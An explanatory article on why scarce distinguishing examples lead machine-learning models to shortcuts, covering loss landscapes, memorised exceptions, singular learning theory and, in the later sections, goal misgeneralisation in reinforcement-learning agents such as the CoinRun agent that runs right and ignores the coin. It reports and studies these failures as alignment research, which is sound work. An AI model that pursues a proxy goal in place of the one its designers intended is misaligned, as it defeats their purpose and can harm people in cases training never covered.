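# Too few training examples, poor local optima and unintended behaviour in machine learning

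## What it means to have too few examples and to settle on a poor solution

Machine learning produces computer programs from examples. To make a program that tells cats from dogs, a developer collects labelled pictures instead of writing rules, then runs a procedure, called training, that adjusts a general-purpose program until its answers match the labels. The adjusted program is the model. When there are too few examples, or some kind of case is rare among them, the model can fit nearly all of them and still behave in a way its designers did not want. Engineers often say that such a model is "stuck in a local optimum", but they use the phrase for three different faults, and a fix for one may not help with another.

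### How training works

Most current models are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these as layers of connected nodes, loosely inspired by neurons in the brain. Each connection has a strength, or weight. When the model makes mistakes in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the model's performance. Weights are the main kind of parameter, which is any number that training can change.

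The algorithm needs a measure of how wrong the model is. For each training example, a loss function compares the model's output with the right answer and returns a number, larger for a worse output. The average of these numbers over all n examples is the training loss:

L(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ)]

Here θ stands for all the parameters and ℓ₁(θ) for the error on the first example. Each example adds one term to the sum, so if a thousandth of the examples are of one kind, they account for a thousandth of the terms.

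Gradient descent is the usual method for lowering this average. Google's online course lesson *Linear regression* describes it in four steps: calculate the loss with the current parameters, find the direction of change that reduces it, move the parameters a small amount in that direction, and repeat until the loss stops falling. The direction comes from the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. Developers usually estimate these slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step, which is called stochastic gradient descent.

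Google's example is a straight line that predicts a car's fuel economy from its weight. The line has two parameters, and the loss plotted over them forms a bowl. Gradient descent moves down the side like a rolling ball, and since the bowl has only one bottom, it ends up at the best line for the data. The loss has this shape for all linear models, but generally not for neural networks.

Even a procedure that minimised training loss perfectly would fall short of the designers' goal, because training loss is only a proxy for it. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, illustrates this with two curves. One shows the error over the whole population of cases, which is the error that matters, and is lowest near 1.1. The other is bumpier because it comes from a limited sample, and it is lowest near 1.0. A procedure that finds the exact minimum of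 the sample's curve therefore still misses the minimum for the population.

Designers also usually want more than a low average error over the population. Intended behaviour means doing the right thing in every situation the model will meet, but a model can have a very low average error and still fail every time in one kind of situation.

### A school bus in one scene out of a thousand

In an invented example, engineers use the decisions of careful human drivers to train a model to choose whether a car should stop or drive on. Every scene has other cars ahead. In 1 scene in 1,000, those cars are driving past a school bus that has stopped to let children off, and the right decision is to stop. In the other 999, the cars ahead happen to do the right thing, whether at a red light, at a crossing or on an open road.

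The rule "do as the cars ahead do" is therefore right in 99.9% of scenes. It is a shortcut, a simple rule that gives the right answer on most training examples for the wrong reason, and every one of its errors falls where children may be crossing. The bus scenes are the distinguishing examples, the only ones on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. (The numbers are made up, but real robotaxis have driven past stopped school buses.)

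Robots that learn by imitation have the same difficulty. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces it to training collections that have little variety within each part and large differences between the parts. The paper's formal condition is that, in the training data, the factors that matter to the task are statistically dependent on those that do not. In the driving example, what the cars ahead do and what the driver should do are strongly dependent, since they agree 999 times in 1,000.

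These failures barely lower the first model's average accuracy, which is 99.9%. Suppose a second model handles every bus scene correctly but makes a mistake in 1 in 500 ordinary scenes, mostly by braking unnecessarily. It scores about 99.8%, so a developer who ranks models by average accuracy will pick the first model, which relies on the shortcut. Ranking them by worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group of scenes where it does worst, reverses the order. The first model scores 0% on the minority group, the part of the data in which the shortcut fails, while the second model's worst-group accuracy is 99.8%.

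*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes the same pattern in existing systems, where average accuracy can be high while accuracy on particular subgroups is unacceptably low. The shortcuts it lists include image backgrounds, uncommon words in text and clinical rules of thumb in medical data. A fresh test set doesn't help much if the engineers draw it the same way as the training set. A random sample of a thousand scenes contains one bus scene on average, and there is about a 37% chance that it contains none.

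### Local optima

The textbook chapter also illustrates this with the curve f(x) = x · cos(πx) between −1 and 2. If x is a model's only parameter and the height of the curve is its loss, the curve has two valleys. The shallow one reaches its lowest point near x = −0.27, at a height of about −0.18, and the deep one near x = 1.09, at about −1.05. A low ridge near x = 0.27 separates them.

Gradient descent that starts to the left of the ridge rolls into the shallow valley and stops. The slope there is zero, and a small step either way increases the loss. This is a local optimum in the strict sense, a solution that no small change improves, although a better one exists elsewhere. When lower values are better, as with loss, mathematicians also call it a local minimum. The outcome depends on the starting point and the step size. Dive into Deep Learning adds that the randomness of small batches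 can knock the parameters out of such a valley.

Training a model with many parameters can also stall at a saddle point. At the centre of the surface x² − y², for example, the slope is zero in every direction, but the surface still falls away along y. A local minimum has no way down in any direction. That condition is hard to meet in a network with millions of parameters, which is one reason to expect saddle points to be far more common than local minima.

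### When the data fit both rules

Suppose the engineers' 1,000 training scenes happen to include no bus scene. The shortcut and the intended rule then give the same answer on every example, and both have the lowest possible training loss. If the model learns the shortcut, it has learned the wrong rule even though training found a best fit and did not get stuck in a poor local optimum.

This is called underspecification. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) gives the definition that D'Amour and colleagues introduced in 2020, under which a training pipeline is underspecified when it can produce many distinct models that validation on similar data does not distinguish but that behave differently in use. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues write in *You Are What You Eat* (2025) that two networks can perform equally well on the training set while computing their outputs in essentially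 different ways, and so behave differently on new cases.

According to Enni and Assent's *Learning by Design* (2021), training examples should ideally be diverse enough to rule out every model except those that work as intended. Real datasets fall short of this, and many models remain consistent with any given dataset. Which model training produces then depends on other factors, such as the type of network or the training method. Researchers call this built-in preference for some models over others an inductive bias, and it may or may not favour what the developers intended.

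A few examples that distinguish the intended rule from the shortcut are not always enough for a model to learn the intended rule. Suppose the engineers collect 10,000 scenes, ten of them with the bus. A large network can learn to follow the cars ahead in general and memorise those ten scenes as separate exceptions. Its training loss is then as low as the intended rule's, but it still drives past the bus in a new scene. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes how ordinary classifiers first fit the majority of examples with the shortcut and then overfit to the few that the shortcut gets wrong.

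### When training misses a better fit

Now suppose the network gets the ten bus scenes wrong instead of memorising them. If the loss is 1 for each wrong decision and 0 for each right one, the shortcut has an average training loss of 0.001 and the intended rule a loss of 0. The intended rule fits the data slightly better, but training has failed to reach it. If no small change to the parameters would lower the loss, the network is at a local optimum in the strict sense.

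It is still unclear how often training leaves a large network in a poor local minimum. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reviews early work that compared loss surfaces to the energy landscapes of disordered magnets and suggested that poor local minima become exponentially rare as the number of parameters grows. But the comparison assumes, among other things, that certain variables are independent, and nobody has verified those assumptions for the networks people use in practice.

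Making a network larger does not guarantee that training will escape poor local minima. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) gives a counterexample in which a network with two inputs has to reproduce the outputs of a fixed network with three units. The learning network's loss surface has a local minimum that is not the best solution, even if the network has many more than three units. The theorem covers only one deliberately simple construction, though, and does not establish how often ordinary training ends in such a minimum.

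Bad local minima may not be the main obstacle. Some rules are easy for a network to represent but very hard for it to find. A standard example is parity, which is whether the number of ones among certain inputs is odd or even. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, examined a class of models that can represent parity but cannot learn it by gradient descent in a reasonable number of steps. They proved that, whenever the model class can represent the target rule, every local minimum whose parameters are as small as possible for the function it computes is a best solution. Saddle points can still stall training in these models when they are so flat that the downward slope is barely detectable. In the parity example, the flatness increases with the number of inputs.

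Rare exceptions can also stall training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a two-layer network whose inputs are long strings of plus and minus ones. The correct label depends on whether the first two entries differ, and four artificial neurons are enough to compute it. The third entry matches the label in all but a small share of examples, so it works as a shortcut. The network learns to use the third entry first, and does so exponentially fast. If the exceptions are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on the common cases and zero on the exceptions. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the correct rule if there were no shortcut.

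That theorem covers a training run of limited length, so the network may be learning slowly rather than stuck. In simulations with a larger share of exceptions, it eventually classified both groups correctly. Missing data and faulty training are therefore harder to separate than they seem, because the examples that favour the right rule can be present but too few to steer training towards it. Part of the reason is that once the shortcut fits the majority confidently, the loss on those examples flattens out and leaves little gradient for further improvement.

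### When an agent never meets the examples it needs

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts itself to earn more. Its actions also determine what data it sees next, whereas in the cases so far engineers supplied the data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that the model and the data then shape each other.

The driving model could learn this way in a simulator that gives a small penalty for every needless stop and a large reward for stopping behind a school bus. Early in training, the penalties teach it not to stop in moving traffic. After that, it may pass a thousand buses without ever stopping behind one and receiving the reward.

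*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) reports an experiment with much the same structure. Agents had to keep to a path, and the researchers added a penalty of 1/128 for each step off it. The penalty did not change the best strategy, since an agent can avoid it by staying on the path. Yet the success rate fell to zero for every type of network tested. The agents wandered among squares already known to be safe until the episode ended at the 128-step limit. When the researchers added a bonus for exploration (trying actions whose results are not yet known), two of the network types recovered to success rates of 0.55 to 0.60, their level without the penalty.

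### One phrase for three faults

People use "local optimum" for all of these. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, a paper on a teaching tool, applies it to an agent on a five-by-five grid with a goal worth 10 points eight steps away and a pit four steps away. Jueng set the reward for falling into the pit to 5 points, and the agent ended up in the pit in all ten runs. Going to the goal was still the better plan, worth 6.38 compared with about 4.0 for the pit, with later rewards discounted. But the pit ended each episode before the agent was likely to find the goal. Jueng calls this "premature convergence to a local optimum" and attributes it to a failure of exploration. This is the loose sense of the term, which covers any case where the agent has settled on something inferior, whatever the reason.

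When the pit's reward was 20 points, the agent behaved in exactly the same way, but this time going to the pit was the best plan under the reward as written, so the fault lay in the reward. Jueng could tell the two cases apart only by computing the best plan and comparing it with what the agent did, and admits to initially misreading the first case. That computation is easy on a grid of 25 squares, but nobody can do it exactly for a car in traffic.

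The loose usage matters because it suggests a remedy. An engineer who hears "local optimum" will think of restarting training from another point, adding randomness or training for longer. These are reasonable things to try when training has missed a better fit. But if the data contain no bus scene, they can produce the right rule only by chance, because the training loss is the same for both rules. The engineer needs scenes in which the bus has stopped and the traffic has not. The agent in the simulator already meets plenty of such scenes, but it has to stop in some of them or learn from a driver who does.

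## Why scarce examples favour a simple rule over the intended one

A driving model can have bus scenes in its training data and still learn to follow the cars ahead. Early in training, the bus scenes barely affect the parameters. Their influence grows later, but by then a large network can memorise each scene instead of learning what a stopped bus means. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, gives a rough estimate of how many rare examples are needed before training favours the intended rule over the simpler one.

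### The pull of rare examples

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. If a share p of the training scenes contain the bus, the gradient of the training loss is therefore

∇L = (1 − p) · g₁ + p · g₂

where g₁ is the average gradient over the ordinary scenes and g₂ the average over the bus scenes. With p = 0.001, the ordinary scenes have 999 times the weight of the bus scenes. If g₁ and g₂ are about the same size, each training step goes almost entirely where the ordinary scenes point.

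*The Average Patient Fallacy* (Azhir, Murphy and Estiri, 2025) describes a medical example. A healthy 23-year-old took a short course of the antibiotic Bactrim for acne, and her lungs failed. The hospital's AI early-warning system never raised an alert. It had been trained largely on lung failure from sepsis, pneumonia and injury, which looks different from a reaction to Bactrim. The paper also gives a general rule, without proof, that if rare cases make up a fraction p of the data, they contribute at most p/(1 − p) times as much to the gradient as common ones. The rule holds only while the average gradient of the rare cases is no larger than that of the common ones, which is a fair assumption at the start of training but a poor one later.

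Suppose the driving model gives each decision a probability, and its loss on a scene is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right decision, which is the usual loss for classifiers. With two possible decisions, the gradient of that loss with respect to the model's output score has a size of 1 minus that probability. An untrained model gives both decisions a probability of 0.5, so every scene's gradient is the same size and the ordinary scenes outweigh the bus scenes by 999 to 1. Once the model follows the cars ahead with 99.9% confidence, the gradient has a size of only 0.001 on an ordinary scene, but 0.999 on a bus scene, where the model is confidently wrong. Multiplied by their shares of the data, the two are now equal. The model can then lower its loss only by treating bus scenes differently from the rest.

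As the ordinary scenes contribute less to the gradient, the model learns less from the evidence many of them contain for the intended rule, such as a red light or a person on a crossing. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect, in which frequent features leave too little gradient for learning rarer ones.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the bias towards simple rules with a network of 500 hidden units that separates two classes of points on a plane. In one arrangement of the points, the network uses both their horizontal and their vertical position. A slight shift of the points makes it possible to separate the classes with a straight line, and the network then reaches a negligible loss using only the horizontal position.

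### Memorising the exceptions

The bus scenes still influence training, but a large network can memorise them instead of learning the intended rule. It can do this because every scene has details that occur nowhere else, such as a number plate or a pattern of shadows.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, isolated this effect with artificial data. They compare the task to telling cows from camels when most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. Each example had one number for the animal, one for the background and, in one version, a set of random numbers unique to that example. The background matched the animal in 90% of the training examples but only half of the test examples. The researchers also made the background signal stronger so the model would learn it first.

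Without the random numbers, the model first relied on the background, then had to switch to the animal to correct its errors on the remaining 10%. It went on to classify new examples of both kinds correctly. With the random numbers, it memorised the exceptions and reached zero training loss while still relying on the background. Bayat and colleagues write that this left "no more incentives" to learn the true pattern.

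They also proved a version of this result for linear models with very large training sets. Training accuracy approaches 100% with or without the random numbers, but with them, the probability that the model's prediction on a new example follows the background approaches 1. The theorem requires many random details in each example, which camera images certainly have, and a shortcut strong enough for the model to learn it first.

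Deep networks can also apply a simple rule to most examples and memorise the exceptions. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces this memorisation to a small set of neurons that strongly affect accuracy on minority training examples but hardly affect accuracy on majority ones. Accuracy on new minority examples remains poor. For the driving model, only tests on bus scenes kept out of training would show whether it had learned the intended rule or memorised the exceptions.

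Giving rare examples more weight does not always make up for their scarcity. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, using photographs of celebrities. They trained networks to recognise blond hair, and gender worked as a shortcut because few of the blond people were men. They weighted the loss so that each combination of hair colour and gender counted equally. The smallest network could not fit all the training photographs, and its test error was 25.6% on the combination it classified worst. Larger networks fitted all the training photographs, but their test error on the worst combination rose above 60%.

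Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large networks tend towards the solution that leaves the fewest examples to memorise. Suppose ten of 10,000 driving scenes include the bus, and reading the road directly gives the wrong answer in 1 scene in 100 because of glare or rain. The intended rule then leaves about 100 scenes to memorise, while the shortcut leaves only the ten with the bus. In simulations with 3,000 examples, larger models did worse on the group with the highest error only when the majority group was large enough and the shortcut was informative enough compared with the intended feature. When the groups were the same size, larger models did better.

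### How many rare examples tip the balance

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, gives a more exact account of the preference for simple solutions. It describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the parameters and updates these probabilities as examples arrive, rather than adjusting a single setting. A region of settings gains probability by fitting the data well, but also by being large. Simple rules occupy larger regions because they constrain the parameters less, so more settings produce them.

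Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the theory to compare a simple, unintended solution with a complex, intended one. After n examples, the weight of the region around a solution is roughly

e^(−n·ℓ) · n^(−λ)

Here ℓ is the solution's average loss, and λ, the learning coefficient, measures the solution's complexity. In classical statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that λ is often smaller in models such as neural networks, where many parameter settings can compute the same function. So λ is roughly half the number of parameters that a solution effectively depends on.

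Let Δℓ be the extra average loss of the shortcut and Δλ the extra complexity of the intended rule. The learner prefers the shortcut as long as n · Δℓ is less than Δλ · ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm. In other words, it prefers the shortcut while

n / ln n < Δλ / Δℓ

The evidence against the shortcut grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the penalty for complexity grows only with the logarithm of that number. The evidence eventually outweighs the penalty, but until then the learner selects the shortcut even though it fits the data less well than the intended rule.

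In the driving example, suppose the shortcut and the intended rule do equally well on ordinary scenes, but the shortcut's loss is 2 units higher on each bus scene. This would happen if the intended rule gave the right decision a probability of 0.95 and the shortcut gave it about 0.13. If the bus appears in 1 scene in 1,000, the shortcut's average loss is higher by Δℓ = 0.002. Suppose also that the intended rule depends on about 20 more parameters, so that Δλ is 10. The ratio Δλ/Δℓ is then 5,000, and n / ln n reaches 5,000 when n is about 54,500, at which point the data contain about 55 bus scenes.

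The table repeats the calculation with other invented values.

| Share of bus scenes | Extra loss on each | Δλ | Total scenes at the switch | Bus scenes at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2 | 10 | 54,500 | 55 |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 10 | 671,000 | 67 |
| 0.001 | 7 | 10 | 13,600 | 14 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 100 | 671,000 | 671 |

The number of rare examples matters far more than the size of the dataset. If the simple rule incurs 2 units of extra loss on each bus scene and Δλ is 10, the number of bus scenes must exceed 5 · ln n for the learner to favour the intended rule, where n is the total number of scenes. When the bus is ten times rarer, the learner therefore needs about twelve times as many scenes in total but only twelve more bus scenes.

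Adding ordinary scenes can make things worse. A developer with 60 bus scenes among 60,000 has more than the threshold of 55, so the data favour the intended rule. If the developer adds 940,000 ordinary scenes and no more buses, the threshold rises to 69 and the data favour the shortcut again.

These numbers illustrate how the threshold behaves, but they are not a data requirement. Nobody knows Δλ for a real driving network, and a tenfold error in it changes the threshold about twelvefold, as the last row shows. The learning coefficient also depends on the data, so it may change when the share of bus scenes does. The formula ignores smaller terms, which matter most when n is small. It compares only solutions that are minima of the loss over the whole population of cases, so it leaves out a network that memorises its exceptions.

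### Real training is not Bayesian

The most serious objection is that nobody trains large networks by Bayesian learning. Gradient descent follows a single path from a single starting point, and may end at parameters to which a Bayesian learner would assign low probability. *Math for AI safety* describes the theory as exact for Bayesian learning but not directly applicable to stochastic gradient descent. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) reports proofs that stochastic gradient descent converges to the solutions the theory favours, but only for a special class of models. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) calls the link to ordinary training conjectural. It also extends the theory to agents trained by reward, and experiments on game-playing agents have measured thresholds in that setting.

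Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, answer the objection with an experiment. They trained small, 2.65-million-parameter transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each training sequence had 16 input-output pairs that followed a hidden linear rule, with some noise. The model had to predict each output from the pairs before it. The hidden rules came from a fixed list, which the researchers varied in length from one rule to 32,768. They also did one run with an unlimited supply of rules.

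There are two good ways to do this task. A general method works out the rule from the pairs alone, so it also handles rules that are not on the list. A specialised method memorises the list and picks the rule that fits best. It is more accurate on the training data but becomes more complex as the list grows.

With lists of 16 to 128 rules, the transformers first approached the general method and then moved to the specialised one. Their error on new rules fell and then rose. With 362 rules or more, they reached the general method and stayed there. Carroll and colleagues estimated from the trained models that the learning coefficient of the specialised solution rose with the length of the list. It overtook that of the general solution at about the length where the transformers began to approach the general method before specialising. The formula predicts this pattern if the number of training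 steps takes the place of n.

The theory matches the experiments only qualitatively. In the theory, the more accurate method must eventually replace the general one however long the list is, but with long lists it never did. The researchers could not say whether the cause was limited capacity, too little training or a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning. The estimated complexity of the specialised solution also unexpectedly levelled off above 32 rules. In some other experiments, networks memorise first and find a simpler general solution later, which this trade-off alone does not explain.

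In this experiment the simpler method was also the one that worked on new cases, so a preference for simplicity does not always favour unintended behaviour. It does when the shortcut is simpler than the intended rule, as in the driving example. The best evidence that ordinary training finds such a shortcut first is LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, which does not depend on Bayesian theory. It concerns stochastic gradient descent itself, although only in a two-layer network.

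### How often training gets stuck in the strict sense

Poor local optima do exist. In *Local Minima in Training of Neural Networks*, Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016) set out to build the smallest datasets that produce them. One dataset has ten points on a plane, five in each class, for a network with two hidden units and nine parameters. They proved that the network has a local minimum where it classifies only four of the ten points correctly, with a loss of 0.58. With different parameter values, the same network classifies eight correctly, with a loss of 0.38.

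The poor local optimum was surprisingly hard to construct, because training kept moving the network out of earlier versions. The researchers had to adjust the positions of the data points by gradient descent until the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters vanished.

On a second dataset, with only four points, larger networks were more likely to fit the data. The hidden units were rectified linear units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Plain gradient descent fitted all four points in 16% of runs with two hidden units and 86% with seven. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, did so in 7% and 69% of runs. Świrszcz and colleagues also show that training can get stuck on any dataset where such a network has to predict a number. If all the units in one layer output zero for every training example, no gradient passes through them, and the network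 can do no better than predict the average.

Larger networks seem to avoid most poor local minima. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) report in a short review of the theory in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* that extremely wide networks have none under general conditions. Even a few extra neurons make training much easier.

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, measured the effect of a few extra hidden units. They trained a two-layer network to reproduce the outputs of a fixed network with 17 hidden units, from 10,000 random starts in each condition. When the trained network also had 17 units, training often stopped at one of several distinct levels of loss above zero. With 19 units, nearly all runs ended close to zero. In the stuck runs, some neurons pointed away from the ones they should have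 matched, and the others compensated so well that the gradient vanished. Huang and colleagues analysed the loss over the whole population, as if the data were unlimited, so more examples would not have helped those networks.

Scarce data can create poor local minima that would not exist with unlimited data. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (2026) examines recovering a hidden list of four numbers from measurements that have lost their plus and minus signs. With between 12 and 64 measurements, there was often such a minimum, but simple training methods seldom ended up in one. The number of poor minima in a loss surface therefore does not reliably indicate how often training ends up in them.

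However, some networks keep bad local minima at any width, and gradient descent can reach them, according to *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (2025). *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) studies training with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. In its small-scale calculations, poor minima of the penalised loss stayed common until the network was very large compared with its training set.

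Martinelli and colleagues found that training often ends in long, nearly flat channels, where the loss keeps falling extremely slowly while some of the weights grow without limit. An engineer who watched only the loss curve would mistake such a channel for a local minimum. The final losses in the channels were similar to those at ordinary minima.

### Failure at a global optimum

A model can reach a global optimum, the best possible fit to its training data, and still have the wrong rule, as with the driving data that had no bus scene. *How Can Deep Neural Networks Fail Even With Global Optima?* (Guan, 2024) constructs extreme cases. In the simplest, the input is a number between 0 and 1, and the right label is −1 below one half and +1 from one half upwards. The network gives the right label at every training point, but its output is a narrow spike around each of those points and 0, which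 is neither label, everywhere else. The spikes can be made so narrow that the network fails on almost every new input.

A version with two inputs fits a million training points with about 4,000 neurons, so the failure does not require more neurons than examples. Guan chose the weights by hand and did not show that training would find them.

### Separate basins with different rules

Language models provide a more realistic case. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied many copies of BERT, an early language model. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and were fine-tuned (trained further) on the same task. They differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer.

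One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog", but not "The dog was scared by the cat", which uses the same words. A model that only checks for shared words gets many ordinary examples right but fails on pairs like the second. The copies performed similarly on ordinary test sentences, but on a test set of misleading pairs, those that relied on shared words did worse than those that used sentence structure.

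The researchers then compared the copies' parameters. For two trained models with parameters θ₁ and θ₂, they calculated the loss at every mixture

α · θ₁ + (1 − α) · θ₂

as α went from 0 to 1. If the loss rises along the way, a barrier separates the models. There were only low barriers between models that used the same strategy and high ones between models that used different strategies. The models therefore fell into two basins, one for each way of solving the task. A second task, recognising questions with the same meaning, gave a similar split.

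Longer training did not generally move a model from the worse basin to the better one. On the second task, some models near the boundary crossed it, but those near the centre of a basin moved further in. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the basins are distinct local minima that can trap training. They also found that the sharpness of a minimum (how steeply the loss rises around it) poorly predicted which strategy the model used.

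"Local minimum" may be too strong a term here. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) points out that a barrier on the straight line between two models does not rule out a curved path along which the loss stays low, so the two basins could be connected. That would make little practical difference, because nothing in gradient descent pushes the model along a level path from one strategy to the other.

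Later work finds the link between basins and behaviour in some tasks but not others. *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) compares adapters (small sets of added weights) trained in English with adapters trained in other languages. For sentence inference and question answering, the English adapter shared a basin with the others and also worked in their languages. For mathematics, a barrier separated them, and the English adapter did not carry over in the same way.

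Chance events before fine-tuning can also affect the outcome. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) uses ten versions of the language model Pythia whose original training differed only in the random seed. The researchers fine-tuned each version on the same facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two facts. The scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.54 for models with 410 million parameters.

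Chance seems to matter most where examples are scarce. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how closely the predictions of language models trained with different random seeds agree. The models agreed sooner and more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones. Larger models diverged for a period, then grew closer again late in training, but smaller models never grew closer again.

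## Agents that learn from reward: rare training situations and actions never tried

An agent trained by reward can lack two kinds of experience. Its designers may seldom put it in situations where a shortcut fails. It may also never try the action that would earn the most reward, even if its training situations are varied.

Reinforcement learning proceeds in episodes, such as one attempt at a maze, and many steps of an episode earn no reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less:

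return = r₁ + γ · r₂ + γ² · r₃ + …

After a batch of episodes, training makes the actions that led to high returns more likely. The agent never receives a description of the goal.

### A coin that was always in the same place

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that stay competent in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. The best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns points only for reaching a coin, which is worth 10. The researchers trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The layouts varied, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

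"Get the coin" and "go right" therefore required the same actions in every training level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the enemies and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, and "go right" is the proxy goal. The reward was correct throughout, so an agent that skips the coin scores badly on the reward it was trained on. In Jueng's grid with the 20-point pit, by contrast, the reward itself favoured the wrong plan.

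From the training levels, the agent could have learned to go to the end wall rather than to keep going right. To tell the two apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it in 114 episodes, and every time it went through and kept going right. The agent's critic, the part that estimates how much reward is still to come, had learned a different proxy from the same levels. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

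The researchers then trained more agents, varying the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels, or about 2,000, greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and larger shares reduced it further. The other 98,000 levels, however varied, could not do this because the coin was always at the end of the level.

Counting collected coins is a poor way to detect the problem, since an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels. A script that only moved right, jumping at random, got it in 55.50%. They attributed the difference to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and getting past obstacles. In one level, the agent jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

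Armstrong and colleagues also tested a proprietary method from their company, Aligned AI. It collected images from 50 of the new levels, without any rewards, and produced two candidate goals, which amounted to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person chose the coin, supplying the single yes-or-no fact that the original levels had lacked. After further training on that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

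### Which proxy an agent picks up

Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in mazes. An agent trained with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. The larger the region, the better the agents did when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. When the cheese is only a few squares from the corner, heading for the corner works almost as well as heading for the cheese, so these mazes probably provide only weak evidence against that strategy.

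In another maze the reward was a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers later gave the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It had learned to follow colour rather than shape, although nothing in its training favoured one over the other.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency, with shape generally influencing agents' choices more than colour did. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, then gave them pairs of objects to choose between. The agents favoured crosses most and the colour black least. Their choices were fairly consistent, and a single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. Together, the two papers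 suggest that the preferred feature depends on details of the images and training, so a designer can't safely assume what it will be.

Most of Brown and Young's agents trained on one object and then on another. They kept their preferences from the first stage through the second, even for features that no longer brought reward. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the second object's new features. If this carries over to larger systems, levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy may help less when they arrive late in training, after the agent has learned the proxy.

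### How rare is too rare

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a condition under which near-perfect training still permits a proxy goal. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is perfect for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return on the true goal by more than an amount C. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is perfect for the proxy is also perfect for the true goal. The condition uses three more quantities:

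- α, the share of distinguishing levels in training (the rest are non-distinguishing)
- β, the larger share of distinguishing levels in use
- ε, the training's tolerance, meaning how far below the best possible average return the finished policy may fall

Their Theorem 1 assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, some policy counts as near-optimal in training but, in use, pursues the proxy goal perfectly and falls short of the best return by more than β · C.

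The proof constructs such a policy by following the proxy goal everywhere. In non-distinguishing levels this costs nothing. In distinguishing levels it costs at most 1, the whole return. The average shortfall in training is therefore at most

(1 − α) · 0 + α · 1 = α

which is within the tolerance. Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing, the tolerance is 2%, C is 0.5, and 90% of the levels in use are distinguishing. A policy that loses at most 0.01 in training can then lose more than 0.45 in use.

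The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. Many policies lie within the tolerance, including the one that pursues the true goal, and the theorem does not model which of them training will find. That depends on inductive bias, which the n/ln n threshold is meant to capture. Designers also usually can't measure ε, because they don't know the best possible return.

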